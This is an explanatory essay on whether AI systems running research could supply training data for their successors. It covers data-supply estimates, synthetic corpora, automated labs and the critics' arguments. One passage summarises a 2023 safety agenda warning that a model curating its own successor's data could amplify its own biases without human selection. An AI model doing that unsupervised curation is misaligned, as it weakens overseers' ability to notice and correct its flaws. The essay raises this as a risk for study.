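# Whether AI systems could automate the research that produces training data for their successors

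## Training data and why its supply is in question

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its output fits a body of training data, so what the model can do depends a great deal on what that data contains. Until recently, nearly all training data came from people, in the form of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, and the supply of such data is finite. Some researchers and companies now argue that AI systems can extend the supply by doing research whose results would help train a successor, meaning the next and more capable model. Whether this could work depends partly on what sort of data a model needs and how much human-produced data is left.

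### What each stage of training uses up

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token averages about 0.8 of a word. The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because these improve its predictions; for example, it is hard to predict the last line of a chemistry exercise without knowing some chemistry.

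Most developers do not publish their training recipes. One exception is the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models from raw data to release. The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then "mid-trained" on about 1.9 trillion more. In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the data mix shifts towards long documents, worked reasoning and records of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

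The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt happens in an environment, which consists of a task, its setting and a way of scoring the result. The verifier is whatever determines if an answer is right, such as a program test, a proof checker, a laboratory measurement or another model. For *K2-Horizon*, the settings included a sandbox for running code, a search engine and a simulated user.

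Pre-training can run short of text, and repeating the same text is only a partial remedy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the benefit of further passes faded after about four. Reinforcement learning can run short of tasks, though it needs relatively little human material because the model writes its own attempts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that reasoning training for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started from tens of millions of tokens of checkable human-made problems and produced trillions of tokens of attempts. A problem stops being useful for training once every attempt at it succeeds, because the scores no longer separate better attempts from worse ones.

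### How much human text there is

The figure most people cite comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute Epoch AI. It estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The calculation begins with Google's index, which they take as a stand-in for the searchable web:

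250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of plain text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues treated each factor as a range and estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of the web is junk, and from filtering experiments they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing duplicates without much loss in performance. Models can also benefit from training on the same text more than once, which the researchers counted as multiplying the stock by up to five. As a rough check, a fifth of 510 trillion, counted three times, is about 300 trillion.

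They then compared this stock with demand. The largest training sets of the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028. The date depends on how developers build their models. Many "overtrain" a smaller model, using more text than is strictly efficient, because a small model costs less to run afterwards. Modest overtraining brought the estimated date forward to 2027, and extreme overtraining to 2025.

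Villalobos and colleagues calculated that after running out of new text, developers could still improve models by making them larger, gaining the equivalent of up to a further hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. They also expected other data sources to take over before then.

This estimate has been unstable. In 2022 the same group put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. The estimate rose about thirtyfold in the next two years, mainly because the view of which text is usable changed. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to work as well as books and papers, which raised the figure about fivefold, and repeating text in training turned out to be fairly harmless, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

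### Where the estimate stands in 2026

Later work has mostly repeated the 2024 numbers. Epoch AI kept the range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens in its 2025 forecast and still thought human text might run out before 2030, but that data in general would not. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, also repeats the 2026–2032 window. Researchers who work on training methods now treat the shortage as a premise. For example, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) starts from the position that data has replaced computing power as the main bottleneck.

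Published training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Two years later, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, *K2-Horizon* describes a shared corpus of 22 trillion, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) one of 25 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) one of more than 32 trillion. The largest of these is about twice the size of Llama 3's set. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it nearly six times the size. If sets now grew 2.7 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the recent past, 32 trillion would reach 300 trillion in 2028, the same year as the old median. At the rate published sets have grown since Llama 3, they would reach 300 trillion in about 2032.

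That comparison makes the supply of human text look larger than it is, because much of the data in the new sets is synthetic, meaning that a model or a program made it. About 10 trillion of the tokens behind *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. For Trinity, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion. Without the synthetic tokens, each set has roughly 12 trillion (assuming that all 8 trillion went into Trinity's mix), which is less than Llama 3 used in 2024, so synthetic data accounts for all of the growth in at least these two cases.

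Most of this synthetic text comes from simple methods. About 6.5 trillion tokens of the Trinity material are web pages that a model rephrased, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. The K2 Team generated solutions to 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks, mostly without checking whether they were right. Human text is still valuable. When the team projected results from small test models to a large one, it found that web text helped more as the model grew, while synthetic mathematics helped small models quickly and then stopped helping. The team therefore chose a web-heavy mix, although the predicted difference between the best and worst mixes was only about two points on its benchmarks.

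Nobody outside the companies can tell how typical any of this is. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 models that anyone can download. For 27 of them, the developers release the finished model but little of what went into it. The documentation for 23 of those 27 gave the size of the training data, but none adequately broke down its subject matter. The audit did not cover closed models, which include the most capable ones.

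*It's All Training* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment, in which the company PleIAs and several universities trained models entirely on synthetic text. They generated this text from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles, expanding about 80 million tokens into almost 80 billion. Their 600-million-parameter model was trained on far less text than a comparable model from Alibaba, but came within a point of it on open-ended tests and within five points on multiple-choice ones. It did badly on tests that rewarded broad knowledge of the web. The models that generated the synthetic text had also learned from human text, so the method reduces the need for human text but does not eliminate it.

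### Ten trillion tokens or three hundred

Companies that say the internet is exhausted tend to cite a far smaller number than Epoch AI's. Two examples concern Periodic Labs, a startup that builds automated laboratories. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by its investor a16z, cites roughly 10 trillion tokens, and Maini's *Periodic Labs* (2026) cites roughly 15 trillion. Both figures measure how much text developers have used to train a model, not how much text exists.

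| What the number counts | Trillions of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top-quality web text in one 2026 corpus | 0.98 | *K2-Horizon* |
| All the graded web text in that corpus | 6.75 | *K2-Horizon* |
| "High-quality" stock, as estimated in 2022 | about 10 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Llama 3's training set (2024) | 15 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4's training set (2026) | over 32 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
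| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 130 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Effective stock, filtered and with repeats | about 300 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Google-indexed web, unfiltered | 510 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Whole web, closed platforms included | 3,100 | Villalobos and colleagues |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. Developers can't download Google's index, so they work from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that now holds over 300 billion pages according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Epoch AI's filter would keep 10% to 40% of the archive's 130 trillion tokens, or 13 to 52 trillion before any repetition. Stricter filters leave less. After combining several crawls and removing duplicates, the K2 Team had 6.75 trillion tokens of web text to grade (other languages and most code came separately), and under a trillion made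 the top grade. So although neither figure measures the whole internet, 10 or 15 trillion is a fair figure for good text that is easy to get, and 300 trillion is a fair guess at what a developer could get from the searchable web with more effort and by training on the same text several times.

Some critics dispute that AI is running out of data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of the world's data, most of which is held by companies, hospitals and governments. But that figure counts bytes of every kind, and a byte of raw video or machine logs can't replace a byte of textbook. Ferguson and Levin (2024) argue more carefully in *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* that, as with oil, only the cheap supply is running out.

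Text that an already strong model can still learn from is scarce, even though models can produce text in enormous volume. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, and a year of that output exceeds the text in any of the training sets above. Villalobos and colleagues remarked, almost in passing, that models will probably need to learn from the real world, including from the results of experiments, if they are to surpass human knowledge of it.

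### Four things research produces

"Research data" can mean at least four things, and they enter training by different routes:

- Finished papers, such as the published report of a trial that compared two blood-pressure drugs.
- Research traces, such as the full log of an agent's attempts to speed up a program, with its reasoning, its code and the forty versions that failed.
- Tasks with a verifier, such as a conjecture in formal notation and a proof checker that accepts or rejects any attempted proof.
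- New measurements, such as the temperature at which a newly made compound starts to superconduct.

AI developers already value scientific papers as training data. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, prioritized them and technical reports when gathering long documents for pre-training. But even a million new papers, at 10,000 tokens each, would add only 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek's corpus. Papers also leave out most of the research behind them, since, as Maini notes, researchers rarely publish negative results.

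A trace of an agent's research includes the work that the finished paper leaves out, and it is much longer than the paper. The closest equivalent in use today is the set of worked solutions in *K2-Horizon*, which makes up nearly 17% of the corpus. *K2-Horizon* deliberately keeps incorrect solutions, on the grounds that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps. However, these are solutions to exercises, while a trace of real research would record work on a question that nobody had answered when the agent began.

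Tasks are used in reinforcement learning, where a model can attempt a single good problem many times. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked solutions to become more valuable for this reason. Research produces such problems as a by-product, because once someone has answered a question, the successor can train on that question along with a way of checking the answer.

Measurements differ from other training data because they come from physical experiments, which are tests whose results come from the world, whether in a laboratory, a clinic or a market. A simulation computes what an experiment would show, so its output is synthetic data. DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold could not have existed without databases of structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. Periodic Labs wants to produce experimental data in bulk, and Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches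 with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* reports that each run of Periodic's laboratories can generate gigabytes of it, including data from failures.

One project can produce all four. An agent searching for a better battery electrolyte would leave a log of its reasoning, a set of conductivity readings, perhaps a paper, and a question with a recorded answer ("Which of these mixtures conducts best?").

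### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI will supply the data for its successors comes in three strengths:

1. The weak claim: AI helps people make the data. People choose the questions, design the process and select what goes into training.
2. The middle claim: AI makes the data alone wherever a computer can check the results, chiefly in mathematics and software.
3. The strong claim: AI makes the data alone in every field, physical experiments included.

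The weak claim is already true, because the 2026 corpora contain trillions of synthetic tokens. The other two claims require automated research, in which AI agents choose or refine the question, run the tests and interpret the results with little human help. In their full form, they also require a closed loop, in which a system's output becomes training data for itself or its successor without human selection.

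The middle claim holds only if the agents' research is worth learning from and the traces and tasks it leaves behind contain something the successor would not otherwise get. Computers can do all of this work, so more computing power produces more of it. The strong claim requires all of this plus a flow of new measurements, which depends on how fast materials form in a furnace, patients respond to a drug, and buyers react to a price.

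## The case that AI-run research will supply the data

People who expect AI systems to supply the data for their successors rarely spell the argument out. It needs five premises:

1. AI agents can do sound research.
2. The results contain something that current models do not already know.
3. Experiments or simulations can deliver results fast enough.
4. Training on the results makes the successor better.
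5. The successor then does better research, and the cycle starts again.

Later sections test these steps. Developers can still gain something useful if the argument fails partway. For instance, if training on research makes the successor better at everything except research, they get a one-time improvement but no repeating cycle. The premises are also much easier to meet in some fields than in others, so the whole argument could hold for mathematics but fail for medicine. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information.

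### An early version from AI safety

In 2023, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler gave one early description of this cycle, which worried them, in a research agenda called "supervising AIs improving AIs". They imagined AI systems that keep looking for better training data and use it to train themselves or a successor. The systems would often get this data by running scientific experiments chosen to fill a particular gap in their own abilities. Many copies could run experiments at the same time.

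A developer can improve a model by changing its training algorithm or its data. Pope and his colleagues tentatively thought changing the data was riskier, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data, while changes to the algorithm had so far seemed to have little effect on the values a model learns. Data work also seemed likely to be automated sooner, since language models in 2023 were far below human level at AI research but could already do many simple data-curation jobs about as well as people.

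They worried most that small faults would grow. Suppose a model has a slight bias against some group of people, and its developer has it clean the next training set by deleting implausible texts. It will delete too many texts that favour the group, so the next model will be more biased and will delete even more. Experiments should give some protection, because a thermometer reading does not depend on the model's biases, though the model would still choose which readings to take.

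### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, make the most general version of the case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that can improve a strong agent. They add that more human data would not be enough, because it cannot contain a theorem or technology that nobody has found yet.

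"Welcome to the Era of Experience" sets as its main condition for a replacement for human data that the data must improve as the agent does. Any fixed recipe for synthetic data eventually fails this test, because the model learns to solve everything the recipe produces. An agent that moves on to harder problems as it gets stronger does not run out of useful data. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

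Silver and Sutton also want an agent's rewards to come from the consequences of its actions, such as carbon dioxide levels for an agent that works on the climate or exam results for a tutor. Today an expert often rates an agent's answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement". If the expert wrongly thinks a proposed experiment is silly, training makes such proposals rarer, and the agent can never get far beyond the expert. People can still supply the reward if they report a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than guess it from the recipe.

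They support this with a thought experiment. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits. One that learned from people 1,000 years ago might explain it in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. An agent that only imitates human reasoning would be stuck with the errors of the people it learned from, however clever it was.

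This is a good argument for some contact with the world, but it doesn't fully support the five premises. Silver and Sutton describe a single agent that keeps learning from its own experience, and most of their examples are applications such as health assistants and tutors. Research is one case among several, and they hardly discuss how one agent's records would help train a different model. They also interpret "the world" fairly loosely. One of their sample rewards for an agent that designs strong materials comes from a materials simulator, which is itself built from existing human knowledge. If the simulator's physics is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong physics.

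### The laboratory as a source of data

Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are trying to automate research that includes physical experiments. In its launch statement, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic says its goal is to create an AI scientist. It calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" because new knowledge appears only when an idea is found to agree with reality. Automated laboratories are meant to provide data that exists nowhere else, including data from failed experiments, but Periodic puts most emphasis on how they give the AI a way to act.

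Periodic's founders explain their training method in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, says that reasoning models learn from programs that grade mathematics and code. Periodic wants to replace those programs with a laboratory. An agent might propose a recipe for a new material and use a quantum-mechanical simulation to check whether the material is likely to be stable. A robot then mixes and heats the powders, and an instrument measures the result. That measurement is the reward, even if it disagrees with the simulation, so training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a good material.

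Fedus gives an example of why the published literature is not enough. An engineer at Periodic looked up the reported values of one physical property and found that they spanned many orders of magnitude. A model that learns from those papers can at best reproduce the spread, because it cannot tell from them which value is right. One careful measurement would settle it. This is probably the clearest case for the premise that research yields something a model does not already know, and it does not require a new discovery. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, the other founder, makes the same point about computation in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, where he says that theory and simulations are not enough in solid-state physics.

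A measurement also needs its context. In *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports Fedus's remark that a set of simulation results from twenty years ago is almost useless on its own, because nobody can tell what its makers were trying to find out or whether they succeeded. Periodic therefore records the hypothesis and procedure along with each result. It once had its scientists wear cameras in the laboratory, but they didn't much like this, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

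In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which has about a trillion parameters. Periodic trained it further on data from the company's own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which reveal how the atoms in a material are arranged. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. This result gives some support to the premise that laboratory data improves a model, but the improvement is in one specialised skill. For the full argument to hold, the successor must be better at research generally.

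Lila Sciences, a Massachusetts company, makes the larger claim. In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*, its chief technology officer, Beam (2026), writes that AI has run out of internet data and that science is the new source of tokens it needs. The company's *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* describes a "flywheel" in which every hypothesis, design, result and interpretation becomes training data for the next generation of its model, and each generation is a better scientist than the last. This also covers the last premise, which Periodic mostly leaves implicit.

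In Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* (2026), the hosts ask Andy Beam about an obvious objection to this as a business, in a version they credit to Sri Kosuri of the biotech company Octant Bio. A company needs data to train a model for drug discovery, but if it already has the data, why does it need the model? Beam agrees that this is a problem for a company that works in one narrow field, but he argues that learning carries over between fields. He says a coding assistant trained only on code would be worse than one also trained on Shakespeare and carnitas recipes. Lila is betting that science works the same way, so that experience with catalysts reduces the number of experiments needed on, say, coatings. Beam says Lila's general model often beats specialised ones. If he is right, a developer would not have to run every experiment in every field, which would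 make the premise about speed much easier to meet.

Two other companies each try to avoid one of the argument's harder steps. PhAI Labs, a new research group, wants to record the judgements that papers leave out, such as why a scientist dropped a hypothesis. According to 机器之心's *从Chat、Code到Discovery，AI开始学着做科学家* (2026), a promotional article, these records would train the next generation of models. Because human scientists make many of the choices, the plan doesn't depend on agents already being good researchers, but the number of scientists willing to take part limits the supply of data. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean founded with three other well-known AI researchers, avoids the slow experiments. Radical Ventures, one of its investors, says in *Discovery Loop* that the company will start by automating machine-learning research and be its own first customer. An experiment on a small neural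 network needs only a computer, and a useful result could improve the system that ran it.

### What Lila's tokens count

In January 2026 Beam wrote that Lila had produced "trillions of scientific reasoning and data tokens", and compared this with the entire internet, which Beam put at about 15 trillion tokens. That figure is actually the size of one 2024 training set. By July Lila's total had reached 10 trillion.

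A model wrote most of Lila's 10 trillion tokens. Beam told Latent Space that they are a mix of English, tool calls and feedback from experiments, and that Lila did not reach 10 trillion by downloading databases of DNA or protein sequences. The tokens are research traces with some experimental check. Beam gave no figure for the share that is measurement.

The share is probably small. If an average trace is 10,000 tokens long, 10 trillion tokens would be a billion traces. Lila's robots carry samples on plates with 96 small wells. If each trace had its own well, Lila would have had to fill over 10 million plates, or more than 11,000 a day for two and a half years. If traces were ten times as long, it would still have had to fill over 1,100 a day. Some experiments test a million variants in a single plate, so this is not a hard limit, but it seems much more likely that a great many traces share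 each result.

In reinforcement learning, one stored measurement can score every attempt at a question. Beam mentioned that Lila can sometimes judge an answer because it has already done the experiment, and that the model sometimes answers without running the experiment and does rather well. So a thousand "experimentally verified" traces, containing ten million tokens, could all have been checked against a single instrument reading.

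Even so, the traces have some value. Beam says the internet contains practically no reasoning traces that an experiment has confirmed, and that Lila's models improved at once when it trained them on some. But the number of tokens is a very poor measure of how much Lila has learned from the world. People also still move samples between some of the instruments, and Beam says Lila has not reached its goal of fully open-ended experimentation by the model.

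### Searching for ideas without a laboratory

Another proposal needs no laboratory. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, starts from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why language models that knew so much had never made a major discovery. AI systems have since made some in mathematics, but the proposal doesn't depend on his premise. Branwen suggests that one thing models lack is idle thought. People keep making odd connections when they are doing nothing in particular, whereas a model works only when someone gives it a task.

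The substitute is a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program picks two items at random from a large store of facts.
2. A generator, which is a language model with a suitable prompt, looks for a deep and non-obvious connection between them. This might be an analogy, a hypothesis or a research question.
3. A critic, which is a model with a different prompt, scores the idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, coherence and usefulness.
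4. If the idea scores well, the program adds it to the store, so that later draws can combine it with everything else.

The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to think of one. It is also hard to exhaust, because a store of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs, and each new idea adds another million. Nearly all of those pairs are useless, but there may be no good way to skip them, since the most valuable connections could be between the items that look least related. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that daydreaming might use up to 20 times as much computation as ordinary work, and says a good version could need even more.

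Hardly anyone would pay 20 times the price for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects AI companies to run the expensive models themselves and use the insights to train small, cheap models for the public. The cheap models would also be harder to copy, because a rival would have to ask the right questions to get answers worth training on, and the whole value lies in connections that nobody would think to ask about.

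The weak point is the critic, which judges whether an idea could lead to a testable hypothesis but doesn't test whether the hypothesis is true. A long enough search against a fixed critic will also find bad ideas that it rates highly. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" for this reason, and wonders if some outside authority should review ideas before the program saves them. A proof checker could do that in mathematics, but chemistry would require a laboratory, and the method would no longer be cheap. Daydreaming therefore looks more useful for generating research questions than for producing results.

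### Research as practice

In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence* (2025), Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42, suggests that training models to do science could make them superintelligent. People usually think of scientific discovery as a use for superintelligence. Goel values research mainly as a way to train models, whereas most of these proposals value it for its findings.

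A research project can take months, and most of what goes wrong is not in the plan. To do well, a model would have to plan over long periods, build on findings as they come in, reason about uncertainty, learn from very few trials and come up with its own questions. Goel thinks the models of 2025 were bad at all of this. Other demanding work, such as running a company, calls for similar skills, but managers usually cannot run a controlled test to see what would have happened otherwise, as scientists can. Goel would also rather train a model on a task that rewards finding the truth than on one that rewards profit or power.

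In this version of the argument, the results need not be new, because the model benefits from practice at doing research. A model could work out the properties of a compound that chemists measured decades ago, and the developer could score it against the published value without running an experiment. But the model may have read the answer during pre-training, in which case it could recall the value instead of working it out. New questions avoid this problem, though someone then has to find the answers to score the model.

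Goel also explains why a model can't learn to do research from papers alone. In pre-training, a model learns most from tokens that are hard to predict. A scientific paper states its main findings in the abstract and introduction, so predicting the rest takes much less ingenuity than discovering it did. Papers also leave out the trial and error. A developer therefore needs either traces of research work or an environment in which the model can do the research itself.

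Goel acknowledges several unsolved problems. Nobody knows how to turn the scientific literature into training environments. Most science needs a physical laboratory or human subjects, and even research that runs entirely on computers would take many orders of magnitude more computing power than companies had built in 2025. The outcome of an experiment can arrive months after the decision that mattered, so a reward at the end is a poor way to identify which steps were good. "I have little clarity on what the training loop even looks like," Goel writes. This is a large gap in the argument, because Goel concludes that this loop will replace the internet as the main source of training data.

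### How much data research would produce

How much data automated research would produce depends almost entirely on whether one counts the findings or the traces. Researchers publish something like three million papers a year. At 10,000 tokens each:

3,000,000 papers × 10,000 tokens = 30 billion tokens

One year of the world's scientific papers amounts to 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training set. If AI agents doubled scientific output, and the new papers were as good as the old ones, the extra papers would add only 0.2% a year to a developer's training set. Filling the whole set with new papers would take 1.5 billion of them, or 500 years of publishing at the present rate.

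Traces are another matter. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second without a break (an assumption, since agents spend some of their time waiting for tools), the run produced:

10,000 agents × 50 tokens per second × 316,800 seconds ≈ 158 billion tokens

So one project lasting less than four days could have generated five times as much text as a year of the world's scientific papers.

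| What is counted | Assumptions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 | 10,000 tokens each | 7 million |
| One year of scientific papers | 3 million papers, 10,000 tokens each | 30 billion |
| Traces from one 88-hour run | 10,000 agents, 50 tokens a second | 158 billion |
| Traces from the same agents running for a year | The same rate, no breaks | 15.8 trillion |
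| Gwern's loop, run once over every pair in a store of a million items | 1,000 tokens per pair | 500 trillion |

Anyone who can afford the computing power will have enough traces. Ten thousand agents could write the equivalent of a 2024 training set in about a year, and the daydreaming loop could produce more text than Epoch AI's estimate of all usable human text.

All that text may contain very few findings. AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* page, which collects AI news, lists a quantum gravity preprint for which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra. If the paper is 10,000 tokens long, that is 40,000 tokens of work for each token of the result. The true ratio is probably lower, since usage figures normally include text the model reads as well as text it writes. But a developer who trained on the full record would still train mostly on steps that led nowhere.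 Some of those steps are valuable because they show how a researcher notices a mistake and recovers from it, but many are repetition.

A developer could also generate more text from the findings. Expanding a year of scientific papers a thousandfold, as PleIAs and its partners did with Wikipedia articles, would produce 30 trillion tokens. The added text might help a model absorb the papers' contents, but it would contain no new discoveries.

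Raw measurements have the same problem and can be cheap. When a Latent Space host heard the figure of 10 trillion tokens, he pointed out that about 3,000 human genomes contain as many letters and would cost roughly $3 million to sequence. Beam replied that Lila's tokens are reasoning traces, not sequences. Earlier in the interview he had said that his own genome adds very little information to a reference genome, and that Lila does not want to keep generating the same kind of data, so its laboratory puts flexibility ahead of throughput.

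## The case that it cannot, will be too slow, or is not needed

Some critics deny that the results would contain anything new. They think most data that an AI system could make for its successor would be like Beam's genome, which would add about three billion letters to a training set, but from which a model would learn almost nothing. Others accept that agents have new ideas but deny that experiments can test them fast enough. A third group doubts that developers need research data at all, because developers can buy data from people or build models that learn from less.

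### A loop with nothing coming in

Jennifer Listgarten, who works on AI and biology at the University of California, Berkeley, was often asked whether AI could make up for the shortage of scientific data by generating training data for another AI. She answered around the end of 2023 in *Nature Biotechnology* with *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT*. A generative model learns the probability distribution of its training data, and she argues that its output contains only the information that went into the model. She compares feeding that output straight back into the same model, with the same training objective, to trying to build a perpetual motion machine, because new information has to come from somewhere else.

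Synthetic data can still help. In one of her examples, a developer with too few protein structures copies each one and rotates the copies at random. Training on the copies teaches the model that a protein is the same protein whichever way it faces. But the developer already knew this, and could have built it into the network's design without making any extra data. Either way, the improvement comes from a person's knowledge of physics.

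AlphaFold 2 improved by training on structures that it had predicted itself, which makes it a possible counterexample. Listgarten replies that it made those predictions for protein sequences found in nature. It also had about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment, and replacing the archive that holds them would cost an estimated $20 billion. Few other scientific problems have nearly this much data. For RNA, a related molecule, there were 1,663 known structures in 2022.

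Listgarten therefore proposes, as a test, that anyone who promotes AI-made data should be able to explain where the new information comes from. Periodic Labs can easily do this by pointing to an instrument. The explanation is harder to give for Gwern's daydreaming loop, because its generator and critic are both language models that probably learned from much the same text. Listgarten's claim resembles a theorem of information theory, and critics often support it with experiments on "model collapse", in which models get worse when they train on their own output.

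Supporters can accept nearly all of this. Listgarten rules out only a model that learns from itself with no check. She allows that a loop can work if an outside procedure filters the output, if a physics simulation generates the data, or if two models with different information teach each other. A proof checker is an outside filter, so her argument doesn't rule out the middle claim. The strong claim includes physical experiments, and her closing advice is to do more of them in the lab, which is roughly what Periodic and Lila are doing.

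### Ideas are cheap and tests are not

The objection about speed has support from Google DeepMind, which builds AI scientists. Its essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, takes its title from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but refutations remain slow and expensive because they still require laboratories and institutions. The company admits that its agents still make things up, but reports that some hypotheses from its Co-Scientist system have held up in laboratory tests. It thinks that in most fields the gap between what agents can propose and what anyone can test is widening.

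AlphaEvolve, another of the company's agents, illustrates the difference. Given a problem written as code and a way to score solutions, it generates many candidates, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next batch. The score is enough to judge a candidate when the goal is a faster algorithm, but when the goal is a catalyst, the score is only a prediction, and a chemist still has to make the winning molecule and measure it.

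Automated laboratories should help, and Google DeepMind is investing in them. But the company says they suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage. They also can't speed up the processes under study, such as cell growth and chemical reactions.

*Conjecture Machines* is about science policy and does not discuss training data, but it has a fairly direct implication for training. An untested hypothesis has no score, so reinforcement learning can't use it. A developer could still add it to the pre-training data, and the successor would learn from it what agents tend to guess.

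A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project takes one month of thinking and five months of testing. If agents reduce the thinking to nothing, the project takes five months instead of six:

6 months ÷ 5 months = 1.2 times as fast

A cleverer agent can overcome a limit on experiments only by needing fewer or shorter ones. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, illustrates this kind of bottleneck with a cotton factory. If the packaging machine is already running at full capacity, automating the weaving saves money but doesn't increase the factory's output. The essay also covers research on computer chips, robotics and medicine, and identifies the number of experiments as the most likely limit in each.

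AI research needs chips for its experiments, even though it needs no furnace or cell culture. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go five times faster with ten times the computing power, which suggests that it was limited more by its capacity to run experiments than by a lack of ideas. AI systems doing the research would need some of the same chips. The magazine concludes that if such a system's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a company should not run it at all and should use the chips for experiments. Discovery Loop, the company that plans to start by automating machine-learning research, will have to deal with this competition for chips.

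Even in mathematics, people can become the slow part. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a proof-writing agent called Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than anyone can review them. This is much less of a problem for training than for mathematicians, since a proof checker can verify a proof that no human has read. The backlog matters for training only if people want to choose which theorems are worth learning from.

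Supporters' main reply is that slow tests can still produce a lot of data. Ten thousand cell cultures take no longer to grow than one, so a big enough laboratory could produce a great deal of data even if every experiment took a month. But if each round of experiments had to build on the last, the laboratory could run at most twelve rounds a year. Slow testing therefore limits the repeating cycle more than the supply of data. Supporters also expect agents to choose better experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

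### Records that mislead

If new experiments are slow, agents could try to learn more from old ones. Codon's *AI for Science*, an early 2023 essay from a biotechnology newsletter, argues that biology's records are too biased and incomplete for this to work well. About half of clinical trials never publish any results. Fewer than half of high-profile papers in cancer biology hold up when other scientists repeat the work. Two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, spent a year finding out why the same protocol gave them different results.

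Failures are especially likely to go unpublished. Codon describes a Stanford study of 221 social science experiments, in which journals published 62% of those with strong results and 20% of those that found nothing. If the same rates applied to 100 ideas, of which 20 work, journals would publish about 12 successes and 16 failures. A model trained on those journals would learn a success rate of more than 40% for such ideas, when the true rate is 20%.

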